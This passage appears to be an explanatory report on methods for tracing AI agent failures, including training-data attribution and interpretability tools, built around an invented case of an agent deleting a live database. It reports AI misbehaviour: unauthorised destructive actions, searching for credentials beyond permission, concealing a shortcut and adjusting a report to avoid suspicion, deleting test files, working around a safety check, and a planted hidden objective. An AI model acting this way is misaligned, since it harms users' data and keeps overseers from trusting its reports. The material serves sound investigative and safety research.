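The engineers can test the credential even after the model is gone. They restore a copy of the database, give the old credential the permissions it had on the live one, and run the delete command by hand to see whether it works.

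## Tracing a behaviour back to training

Replays can show that the maintenance agent often deletes databases on little evidence, but not how the model developed that tendency. One of the engineers' four candidate causes was training that rewarded finishing tasks. To test it, investigators have to connect the model's behaviour to the data and rewards used to train it. Training-data attribution, one part of this work, estimates how much particular training examples contributed to a behaviour.

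### Training the model again

The most direct test is to train the model again without the suspect data. Suppose the provider in the invented case suspects 5,000 training examples in which an agent deleted something without asking and earned a reward. It trains one group of models on all the data and another without those examples, then gives each model the recorded context from the incident and counts the deletions. Each group needs several models because the starting weights and the order of the examples vary randomly between training runs, so two models trained on the same data can delete databases at different rates.

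Training a large model is so expensive that few providers would do it ten times for an investigation. Testing examples one by one is impractical even for small models, since a million examples would need a million training runs. Researchers therefore retrain small models, or repeat only the last stage of training, and use estimates for the rest.

Retraining also has a limitation for investigators, who want to know how a particular model would have behaved with different data. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC* that an average over retrained models instead shows how a new model would behave. They solve this by fixing everything random in training, so that the second run starts from the same weights and takes the remaining examples in the same order. A provider can do this only if it recorded the starting weights and the order of the examples.

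### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the result of retraining without doing it. Suppose training has found the weights θ* that minimise the average loss over N examples, where the loss ℓ(z, θ) measures how badly a model with weights θ predicts example z. The gradient ∇ℓ shows how an example's loss changes as the weights move. At the minimum, the gradients of all the examples cancel out:

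Σ ∇ℓ(z_i, θ*) = 0

Now remove example k. The remaining gradients add up to −∇ℓ(z_k, θ*) instead of zero, so the weights have to shift by some amount Δ until the gradients cancel again. The size of the shift depends on the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the gradients change as the weights move. The Hessian, H, is a table of these curvatures, averaged over all N examples. Shifting the weights by Δ changes the remaining gradients by roughly N × H × Δ, so

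−∇ℓ(z_k, θ*) + N H Δ ≈ 0

Δ ≈ (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z_k, θ*)

Suppose a model is a single number θ, fitted to the data 1, 2 and 9. With the loss ½(z − θ)², the best θ is the mean, 4. The gradient for the example 9 is 4 − 9 = −5, and the curvature is 1. The formula therefore predicts that removing 9 would shift θ by −5/3, from 4 to 2.33. The true value after removal is the mean of 1 and 2, which is 1.5.

The formula underestimates the shift because it still uses the curvature of all three examples after one has been removed. Dividing −5 by 2 instead of 3 gives a shift of −2.5, which brings the result to exactly 1.5. This error hardly matters when an investigator removes one example in a million. But if they remove a fifth of the data, the formula predicts only 80% of the true shift, even in this simple case.

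To predict how the weight change Δ would affect behaviour, the investigator chooses a measurement, such as the log probability that the model writes "delete" in the recorded context, and multiplies its gradient by Δ. If the result is negative, removing the example would make deletion less likely, so the example had pushed the model towards it. Papers differ on the sign convention. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score marks an example whose removal would lower the model's confidence in its output.

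Neural networks break the assumptions behind the formula. Training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, and different runs end with different weights. The Hessian can also be too large to store, let alone invert. For a model with 7 billion weights, it would have 49 billion billion entries.

### From small networks to language models

Statisticians had used influence functions for decades before Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). Grosse and colleagues applied them to language models with at least 810 million weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), using EK-FAC to approximate the Hessian layer by layer.

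Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the effect of a small adjustment to the finished model, which takes less computation than retraining it. They studied only pretrained models, and warn that their results concern why a response was in the model's initial repertoire, not why the final assistant gave it over another. An investigator of the deleted database mostly needs to know why the assistant deleted it rather than doing something else.

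Another method, TRAK, uses random projection to compress each example's gradient into a much shorter list of numbers. It then compares these lists and averages the results over several trained models.

Researchers usually check such methods with the linear datamodeling score:

1. Remove a random subset of the training data, such as 1%, and retrain the model.
2. Measure its loss on a chosen test example.
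3. Use the attribution method to predict that loss without retraining.
4. Repeat this for many subsets, then compare the order of the predicted losses with the order of the true ones.

A perfect match in order scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0. Suppose a method predicts that four retrained models will rank A, B, C, D from lowest to highest loss, and the true order is A, C, B, D. B and C are each one place off, so the score is 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8.

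By this measure, the established methods did badly on neural networks. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets from an image classifier's training data, these methods scored about 0.25. In their test on a fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small language model, TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing.

The paper's own method, MAGIC, scored 0.96 and 0.97 on the same tests. It avoids the Hessian and works backwards through the training run. At each step it reloads the saved weights and the batch of examples, and calculates how the final measurement would change if each example had counted slightly more. It then adds up these effects over all the steps. The result is exact for very small changes in the data. MAGIC's predictions get worse as more data is removed, because it assumes that effects simply add up.

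MAGIC needs a separate pass through training for each output it explains, and each pass takes three to five times as much computation as the training itself. For researchers who want to study thousands of outputs, *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic et al., 2026) reduces the computation by measuring combinations of outputs, though the language model in its tests had only 92 million weights. An investigator often has just one harmful output to explain, and for a single output MAGIC was faster than TRAK and EK-FAC on the image classifier. But even one pass takes too much computation for a leading model, so for now the method suits fine-tuning and small models.

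The high scores also come from tests that removed training examples at random. An investigator would remove examples because they look suspicious, which can change the model much more than removing the same number at random. A method that adds up small effects is less reliable for large changes.

### Searching for matching text

An approach that takes much less computation is to search the training data for text that resembles the output. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, does this for the institute's OLMo models. It searches trillions of words of training data for passages that match parts of an output word for word, and returns them within seconds.

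A match shows that the model had the chance to learn the passage, which can matter in a dispute about copied text or leaked private data. It doesn't show that the passage influenced the output, and the tool's developers warn users not to treat matching documents as causes. If a search for the agent's sentence "this database is retired, so it is safe to delete" finds a similar line in an old manual, the model might still have written the sentence without the manual, having learned each part from thousands of other texts. The search also couldn't find a training reward for finishing tasks, because a reward isn't text.

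Influence methods can also favour training data that resembles the output only on the surface. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, studied a model that answered a question about revenge with violent advice and also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. When they traced the exact wording of the answer, the most influential groups of training data concerned topics such as legal terms and tax relief. When they instead traced the strength of an "evil" trait inside the model (the next section explains how researchers find such traits), the most influential groups concerned criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

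### Narrow data, broad behaviour

A harmful action may result from training data on an unrelated subject. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for instance by saying that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

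The researchers identified the cause by comparing training sets. Searching the data for statements about enslaving humans would have found nothing. But when they kept the insecure code and changed the requests so that users asked for it for a security class, the broad misalignment didn't appear. So the code alone wasn't enough to cause it, and the apparent intention behind the code mattered.

That comparison covers the dataset as a whole. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) asked which examples within such a dataset matter most. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, then collected ten answers to each of 44 test questions. A judge model scored how misaligned each answer was. To build their target, they weighted each answer's gradient by how far its score differed from the average for that question, which largely cancelled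 out features that all the answers shared, such as being in English. They ranked the training examples by their estimated influence on this target, removed some, and retrained the model 12 times for each test.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random 20% | About 45% |
| Most influential 20% | About 40% |
| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |

The ranking contains information, since removing the same number of examples raised or lowered the rate depending on where they ranked. A filter that ranked the examples by how harmful they looked did worse, as removing the advice it rated most harmful made no significant difference.

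But the model was still misaligned when trained without the most influential fifth of the data, and training on a random 5%, about 295 examples, produced misalignment at roughly the full rate. By the but-for test, hardly any part of this dataset caused the misalignment, though the dataset as a whole did. The same problem arose with the two notes, since either could have misled the agent on its own. An investigator who removes a suspicious batch, retrains the model and still finds the behaviour hasn't ruled out that batch as a cause.

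The rankings also depend on the model. Scores from different training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars, and sometimes negative for bad advice about careers and education. A regulator therefore can't compute scores on a public model and assume they apply to a provider's private one. The scores also don't show why an example matters. Clearly wrong and overconfident advice tended to have more influence, but the link was only moderate, and Paulo and colleagues found no convincing explanation.

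### When attribution methods disagree

Kowal and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, ran similar removal tests on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful. Tracing the trait separated harmful from harmless examples better than tracing single outputs. They also tried faster methods that don't use gradients and instead measure how strongly each example activates the trait. The fastest took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for ordinary influence functions. It worked well when the training data resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed completely when it didn't, as with a dataset of mistakes in school mathematics. This makes it less useful to an investigator, who can usually find obviously related data without help.

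Scores from the two kinds of method often agreed only weakly, and Kowal and colleagues conclude that the methods measure different notions of influence. In a dispute, each party could choose the method that favours its case. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns of this risk, including that someone might ignore negative results from one method and report results from another. Investigators can guard against it by choosing the method before they see any scores and by confirming its main finding with at least one retrained model.

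### Data with no visible sign of the trait

Sometimes a person could read every training example and find nothing suspicious. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model in its system prompt that it loved owls. They had it continue lists of numbers and kept only the answers made up entirely of numbers and simple punctuation. Then they fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of these answers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before the fine-tuning and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

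A harmful trait passed to the student in the same way when the teacher was a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. The researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions. Students trained on numbers from ordinary teachers almost never gave such answers.

The transfer generally failed when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers don't contain a hidden message that every model could decode. Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical explanation for part of the effect. If the student starts from the same weights as the teacher did, one small training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any subject, can't move the student's weights away from the teacher's. Learning to produce the teacher's numbers can therefore also give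 the student the teacher's other tendencies.

Neither text matching nor a filter that reads examples for meaning can trace a student model's preference for owls to the lists of numbers it was trained on. Gradient methods don't need the examples to look relevant, so they could in principle give the lists a high score. But if each of 10,000 lists contributes a tiny amount, no individual list will stand out. Comparing whole datasets does work, and the researchers did this as their control. They trained one student on numbers from a teacher prompted to love owls and another on numbers from the same model without the prompt, and only the first came to prefer owls.

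In the invented case, the provider might have trained the agent's model on mathematics solutions written by an older model that was quick to delete things. Those solutions would contain no deletions. The useful evidence would be a record of which model wrote which training data, and which base model that model came from. Providers should keep this record even for data that looks harmless.

### Finding the stage instead of the example

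If individual examples are hard to identify, investigators can look for the stage of training at which the behaviour appeared. Providers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. In the invented case, the provider could run each checkpoint 100 times in the recorded context. If the agent deletes the database in 20% of runs after supervised fine-tuning and 80% after reinforcement learning, the provider can compare the checkpoints in between to see when the rate rose.

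In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) combined attribution with a comparison of two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from before and one from after a stage that trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The earlier checkpoint refused harmful requests, but the later one sometimes complied if the request ended with a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". Xiao and Aranguri found this behaviour, which nobody had planted, by grouping prompts whose answers had changed in similar ways.

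To trace the change in behaviour, they represented it and each training pair as directions in the earlier model's internal activity. For the change in behaviour, they subtracted the old answer's activity from the new answer's. For each training pair, they subtracted the worse answer's activity from the better answer's. They then ranked the 378,341 pairs by how closely their directions matched that of the behaviour change. Some of the pairs that matched well were mislabelled, with the "better" answer complying with a harmful request and the "worse" one refusing.

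Retraining confirmed the link. Removing the top 30,000 pairs cut the rate of harmful answers by about 63%, to 2.9%, and swapping their labels instead cut it by 78%, to 1.7%. This is good evidence because the behaviour arose in ordinary training and the researchers tested the cause directly. Ranking the pairs cost about $30, but every test required repeating the whole training stage, so they examined only one behaviour in detail. They used OLMo because, they say, no other recent and competitive family of open models is released with the data, code and checkpoints needed for such a test.

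### Changes that matter only together

A new version of a model usually combines several changes to its training. An investigator can add each change separately to the old version, or remove each one from the new version. The two approaches can give opposite answers. Suppose a provider made two changes before the incident, a new reward and new data, and retrained the model in all four combinations. These are invented deletion rates:

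| Changes included | Harmful only together | Either one enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% |
| New reward only | 12% | 80% |
| New data only | 13% | 80% |
| Both | 80% | 80% |

In the first column of rates, the two changes cause the harm only when combined. Adding them one at a time therefore makes both look harmless, although removing either from the full update solves the problem. In the second column, either change alone produces the harm, so removing one at a time makes both look irrelevant. A provider needs to test both adding each change alone and removing each from the full update. Trying every combination quickly becomes expensive, since five changes require 32 versions.

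The update that made GPT-4o overly flattering in April 2025 may have been a case of the first kind. OpenAI first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Its fuller account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), lists changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

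OpenAI called this an early assessment and reported no retraining with individual changes removed. Rolling back to the previous version gave users more balanced answers, which is good evidence that the update as a whole caused the problem, but the rollback reversed every change at once, so it can't show which were responsible. The claim that each change had looked beneficial by itself is also weaker than it sounds. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so one change could have made the model much more flattering without anybody measuring the effect. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but so is the simpler one that the new reward caused most of the sycophancy.

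The company had more evidence in a later case. From GPT-5.1 onwards, its models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Investigators then compared reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned the creatures with outputs that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

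This didn't explain the mentions of goblins in ordinary conversations, where that reward had never applied. But during training, mentions without the Nerdy prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it, and OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from conversations with the prompt to those without it. OpenAI also found many creature words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, and describes how such a habit can grow stronger when developers train a model further on its own outputs.

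The evidence for the Nerdy reward is much stronger than in the GPT-4o case, because OpenAI examined what the reward favoured. It is less certain that the reward caused the behaviour to spread to other conversations, since two rates that rise together may have a common cause. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but gives no figures for a model trained after those changes. The investigators could also measure this behaviour by counting the word "goblin", and they won't always have such a simple measure.

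### When the model writes its own training data

Most attribution methods assume a fixed dataset. In reinforcement learning, removing one of the model's own attempts (rollouts) changes the model slightly, so it writes different rollouts in every later round. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu et al., 2025), which presents itself as the first study of attribution for this kind of training, describes this problem and avoids it by measuring influence only within a single round.

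Judging a training experience by its effect after one round can give the wrong answer. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found experiences in a simulated moon-landing task that looked harmful after one round but helped the system in the long run. Their method follows an experience's effect through later rounds, including its effect on the weights and on the new data that the changed system collects. On two simulated walking robots, the method had linear datamodeling scores of 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a method that ignores later effects.

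These scores are low, and the systems weren't language models. Including the effect on new data made almost no difference to the scores, but the test covered only two consecutive rounds, so such effects had little time to build up.

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested attribution on a small language model with a planted habit. The model was supposed to answer "QZXBT" whenever a prompt contained the invented word "frobnitz". Early in training, some rollouts containing "QZXBT" received a bonus reward, so Nautiyal knew which rollouts were responsible for the habit.

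The standard methods identified the responsible rollouts at more than four times the rate of chance, but mostly by finding the steps in which the model learned anything at all. Ranking the training steps by gradient size, without any reference to the habit, did about as well. The model wrote four answers to each prompt and training compared their rewards, so the model learned nothing when all four rewards were the same. The bonus made the rewards differ, which produced larger updates. Among the steps in which the model learned something, no method did noticeably better than chance.

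Scoring each rollout separately gave unstable results. A method that seemed to detect the habit after one training run failed after another run with identical settings. In one case, the result changed when Nautiyal had the same trained model generate new answers. Gradients for the word "QZXBT" alone were more consistent across the three training runs, so looking at single tokens may work better. This is one researcher's preprint about a very small model, but it gives investigators a practical check. Before trusting a ranking of rollouts, they should see whether gradient size alone produces a similar one.

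The scores were inconclusive, but retraining gave a clear result. In an earlier, closely matched experiment, retraining without the rewarded rollouts lowered the habit's rate by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect.

Nautiyal's setup also shows how comparing checkpoints can mislead an investigator. The model needed ten supervised examples of the habit before reinforcement learning could strengthen it. An investigator who saw the habit become more frequent during reinforcement learning might blame only that stage, although the habit also depended on the earlier examples.

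Some dispositions may not come from a small set of training examples. Nautiyal cites work by Blank and colleagues, who found that the examples contributing to sycophancy were spread across a whole preference dataset, so filtering them out would have meant discarding much of the dataset.

For the maintenance agent, the provider would therefore do better to test the effect of the reward for finishing tasks than to search for individual rollouts that caused the behaviour. It could restart from the last checkpoint before reinforcement learning, train several models with that reward and several without it, and count how often each deletes the database when run in the recorded context. It should also give every model some harmless clean-up jobs to check that it can finish tasks, because a model that never learned to do so would also delete fewer databases, and that wouldn't show that the reward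 had made the agent careless.

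## Looking inside the model

To find out what the model computed in the run that deleted the customer database, investigators can examine the network's internal values at the point where it wrote the command. If the provider showed that a reward for finishing tasks had made the agent careless, that would explain a tendency but not what the model computed in that run.

If the weights and the complete text of the run survive, the provider can feed the recorded text through the network and compute nearly the same values as before, without waiting for the same run to happen again. The software doesn't choose any words at random because the record already contains them all, so on most models only small rounding differences remain.

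Researchers call these values activations. Anyone with access to the model can print every activation and every weight, but the model is still opaque because none of these numbers can be read as a reason for what the model did. In an ordinary program, a variable named "is_live" might hold a 1 or a 0 to record whether a database is live. In a language model, that information may be spread over thousands of numbers, each of which also helps to represent other things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains that one neuron often has many seemingly unrelated functions, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons.

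### Detecting a concept

Most tools for reading activations treat a concept as a direction in activation space. A probe is a simple formula that measures how far an activation points in that direction. To build one for "live database", researchers can collect activations from texts about live databases and texts about retired ones, average each group, and subtract the retired average from the live one.

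Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with an average of (3, 1) for live databases and (1, 2) for retired ones. Subtracting the retired average from the live one gives (2, −1), so the probe's score is twice the first number minus the second. The live average scores 5 and the retired average scores 0. If the activation in the recorded run is (2.5, 1), it scores 4, which is much closer to the live average's score.

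A probe can find only a concept that somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the model's activations, doesn't have this restriction. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here h is the activation, each d is a direction, called a feature, and each f is that feature's strength. For any given word, most strengths are zero. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts in which it is most active, so the label is an interpretation. One of the features that Lindsey and colleagues grouped under "Texas" responds to text about Texas law and government, but the law part was irrelevant to their question.

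A high probe score or an active feature is evidence that the model represents a concept, but not that the concept affected what the model wrote. For example, if the agent's context contained connection statistics for the customer database, a probe might detect the concept "live" because of those statistics, even if the delete command didn't depend on them.

### Changing a concept

To test whether a representation matters, researchers change it and see what the model writes. Activation steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation, while activation patching copies activations from one run into another. Both are forms of counterfactual replay that change the model's activations instead of its context.

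Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated features for California, found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the answer depended on an intermediate step representing the state, since a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not have produced the capital of California.

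Steering, like inserting a handwritten sentence into a chain of thought, can produce activations that never occur in normal use. Strong steering can also change the output even if the concept had little effect at its original strength. Researchers therefore compare the result with the effect of steering in random directions and try several strengths.

### Tracing a path to the output

An attribution graph is a proposed map of the steps between a prompt and one word of the output. To make one, Lindsey and colleagues built a replacement model that approximates the original, with 30 million features in place of its neurons. For each prompt, they added error terms to account for what the features did not reproduce. They then calculated how strongly the active features promoted or suppressed one another and the output word. Finally, they removed the weak links and grouped related features by hand.

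For the Dallas prompt, the graph has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". It also has direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin", so two routes operated at once. Almost every prompt studied had such parallel routes. An investigator who blocks one route and gets the same output therefore hasn't shown that the route was inactive. *ADAG* (2026), which automates the interpretation of these graphs, notes that earlier work found very similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

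The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Each graph describes the replacement model, so they treat it as a hypothesis and test it by intervening in the original model.

Internal evidence can contradict a chain of thought. In one of their cases, the model wrote out what looked like a calculation, but the graph indicated that it had started from a target answer and worked backwards to an intermediate value that would fit.

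### A model with a planted objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a test of whether investigators could discover a model's hidden objective. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's outputs during training. Four teams investigated it without knowing the objective. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective using sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the data. The fourth could only prompt the model, and failed. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the result shows that access helped, but not how much the evidence from inside the model contributed.

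Lindsey and colleagues later examined a model with the same kind of objective. The features for reward-model biases were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, even when the biases were irrelevant, so investigators couldn't tell from this activity alone which answers the features had influenced.

One of the trained biases was to add chocolate to recipes. When a user asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". In the attribution graph, the bias features contributed only weakly to this answer. Features for ordinary recipes, which training had apparently linked directly to chocolate, contributed more. But when the researchers steered against the bias features, the answer changed to "vegetables".

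The hidden objective might look like a minor influence to an investigator who has only the graph, and decisive to one who has only the steering result. The two findings are compatible because a small influence can decide a close choice. Steering against a feature can push its activation below zero, which goes further than removing the feature, so the steering result isn't quite a but-for test.

### Turning activations into words

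Newer tools produce words instead of scores. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), by Gurnee and colleagues, introduces the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later. For each layer of the network, the researchers measured how a small change in the activation would affect the final layer, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts. The average is a table of numbers, J, and the lens is

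lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here norm rescales the numbers, W turns them into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities using the formula from the first section with the temperature set to 1.

The top words often name something that appears in neither the prompt nor the output. In the model trained to exploit reward-model biases, they included "reward" and "bias". In some safety tests they included "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations could make the model behave harmfully when it otherwise had not.

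Because the lens averages over many prompts, it measures what an activation generally makes a model inclined to write, not what the activation did in one run. It covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise. The researchers also found that a model can do much automatic processing without the representations the lens detects, so the model may have used the information even if "live" is missing from the list.

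Other tools produce whole sentences. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. They report that these oracles matched or beat the best existing methods on auditing benchmarks. An investigator could ask an oracle, "Does the model represent this database as in use?" But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes cases where a fine-tuned oracle fails to report a concept that is present in the activation. An oracle's stated confidence may not help much either. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that, in steered oracles, the internal direction for stated confidence was almost unrelated to the direction for correctness.

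*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does not need questions with known answers. It involves training two language models together. The first, the verbalizer, describes an activation in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close.

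In one test, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and a tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had computed 491 before calling the tool and relied on that result. An attribution graph supported this, showing that both numbers influenced the answer but that the model's earlier result had more effect. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the word where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

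AI agents with this tool also did better than agents without it at finding the root cause of the behaviour in Marks and colleagues' model. Some succeeded without seeing the training data, which is more direct evidence that looking inside a model can help than the original contest provided.

The descriptions contain many false details, however. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic released. They had one language model answer questions about the original text using only the description, and had a judge check each claim in the description against the original text:

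| Model whose activations the tool describes | Correct answers about properties of the text | Claims that the text contradicts or doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

Both columns can be high because a description often gets the subject right and the details wrong. For a text about a performer's real name, one description correctly identified the topic but gave several invented names. Training rewards any wording that helps the reconstruction, whether or not it is true. When Lek and colleagues trained their own versions on three models, the share of unsupported claims rose as the reconstructions improved, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that it stayed roughly flat.

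The judge could check only whether the text supported a claim, and nobody has verified descriptions of the model's internal states to compare claims against. The last column therefore doesn't measure how often claims about the model's computation were wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend relying on general themes and on claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens, since they found those more likely to be true.

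### Internal evidence of real misbehaviour

Anthropic used several of these tools together in the April 2026 system card (the report that accompanies a model's release) for Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers used early versions of the model to study misbehaviour in training and in the company's own coding sessions. They say the results may not represent the final version.

In one session, the model lacked the credentials it needed to finish a task and searched for them in places the user had not authorised. The transcript showed this search, and the internal evidence showed that features for security risks and unsafe code were active during it. The verbalizer's descriptions also mentioned risk. Anthropic concluded that the model represented the actions as potentially unsafe, but found no clear evidence that it represented them as wrong.

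An investigator can't infer from a feature's label whether the feature made a behaviour more or less likely. When the researchers amplified the "unsafe and risky code" feature, the model searched less, often because it stopped and refused to continue. It also searched less when they suppressed the feature, because it pursued the task by ordinary means. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky idea and a negative judgement of it. At low strength it may introduce the idea, and at high strength it may trigger a refusal.

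Anthropic also ran causal tests on destructive actions, including changes to live databases that no user had authorised. The researchers cut real transcripts just before the action and had the model continue from there many times. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model reason less before acting and take more destructive actions. Steering towards frustration, paranoia, or traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" had the opposite effect. In transcripts without steering, destructive actions tended to follow higher activity in the positive emotion directions and lower activity in the others. Together, these results make a good case that the representations affect how often the model does damage. But the results are averages over many runs, so they don't establish what caused any one action.

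The evidence is weaker for two episodes in which the model seemed to hide what it had done. In one, it had been told not to read certain records, which contained the answer to its task. An overly broad search returned the answer anyway, and the model used it and adjusted its report to look less suspicious. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, but features for cheating became active once the answer appeared. Anthropic took this as a sign that the search was an accident. That is reasonable, because the later activity shows that the dictionary contained features for cheating that could have been active earlier. But the transcript already showed the model reasoning about how to avoid suspicion, and Anthropic reports no causal test for either episode.

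In another case, the model deleted a test file despite an instruction not to modify test files. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of tokens, though the model never wrote about one. The sparse autoencoder showed no feature for a grader. Anthropic trusted the descriptions because they were so persistent, and suspects that its autoencoder was too small to learn the feature. It says it didn't test whether this hidden reasoning about grading affected the output.

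The same tools can help check a replay. In simulated audits, 7.6% of the model's turns showed signs that it represented the situation as a test, compared with about 0.3% in ordinary coding sessions. In most of those audit turns, the model didn't write that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the relevant representations, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly. Engineers who replay an incident could therefore compare these signs in the original and edited contexts, instead of relying on what the model writes about being tested.

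### Did the agent represent the database as live?

In the invented case, the provider could apply a probe at the point where the agent named the customer database in its delete command. The hard part is choosing the examples used to build the probe. If every retired database in the examples comes with a note containing the word "retired", the probe may detect only that word. The provider needs examples in which the note is wrong and activity records show that customers are still using the database. It also needs pairs of texts that differ only in which database is live, because a probe that detects only the general subject of retired databases can't show which one the agent represented as retired.

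The provider would then restart the run before step 7, where the agent chose which databases to delete, and strengthen the "live" direction for the customer database. It would compare how often the agent deleted that database with the 80% rate without steering and with the rate when it strengthened random directions instead.

| Probe reading in the recorded run | Deletions when "live" is strengthened | Best-supported explanation |
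|---|---|---|
| Retired | Fall sharply | The agent misunderstood the database's status, and the misunderstanding mattered |
| Retired | Hardly change | The agent misunderstood, but might have deleted the database anyway |
| Live | Fall sharply | The information was present, but too weak to decide the choice or not used in it |
| Live | Hardly change | The agent deletes databases that it represents as live |

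In Ezell and colleagues' scheme, the first row is a failure of understanding and the last is a failure of decision-making. "Hardly change" is ambiguous because the provider may have found a direction that correlates with live databases but that the model doesn't use. Before relying on the second or fourth row, the provider should show that the direction affects the model's behaviour in another task, such as answering whether customers can still log in.

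Even the last row wouldn't show that the agent recognised that the employee didn't want the deletion. That is a separate concept and needs its own test. In another Mythos Preview session, features for evasion and policy violations were active as the model worked around a safety check, but the verbalizer described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the workaround itself, not a judgement that it was wrong.

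When Anthropic monitored training, it flagged a transcript if a feature's peak activity was in the top 1% of a comparison set, then discarded groups in which the model was merely reading or writing fiction about the concept. Checking many features against such a threshold also produces false positives, just as testing many changes in a replay does, so the provider should name the features it expects to find before it looks.

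The software company cannot do any of this itself unless the model's weights are public. Otherwise, it depends on the provider, which has a stake in the result and may have deleted the weights of a retired model. The provider also needs the company's log of the context exactly as it was assembled, or it will calculate activations for a text that the agent never received.

Researchers also haven't tested attribution graphs on long runs. Each graph explains one token. Lindsey and colleagues' examples use short prompts, whereas the agent's context at step 9 contained the results of eight earlier steps. They estimate that a trained person needs one to two hours to understand a graph when the method works, not counting the follow-up tests. The graphs take the model's attention patterns as given, so they could show that the word "retired" in the note promoted the word "delete", but not why the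 model drew on the note instead of on signs that customers were still using the database.

If the provider examines the model's internals and finds nothing suspicious, that is weak evidence that the model was sound. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would quite likely miss a computation that matters for safety, and that a clean result should change an assessment of a model's danger only very modestly.

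## A full investigation: the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

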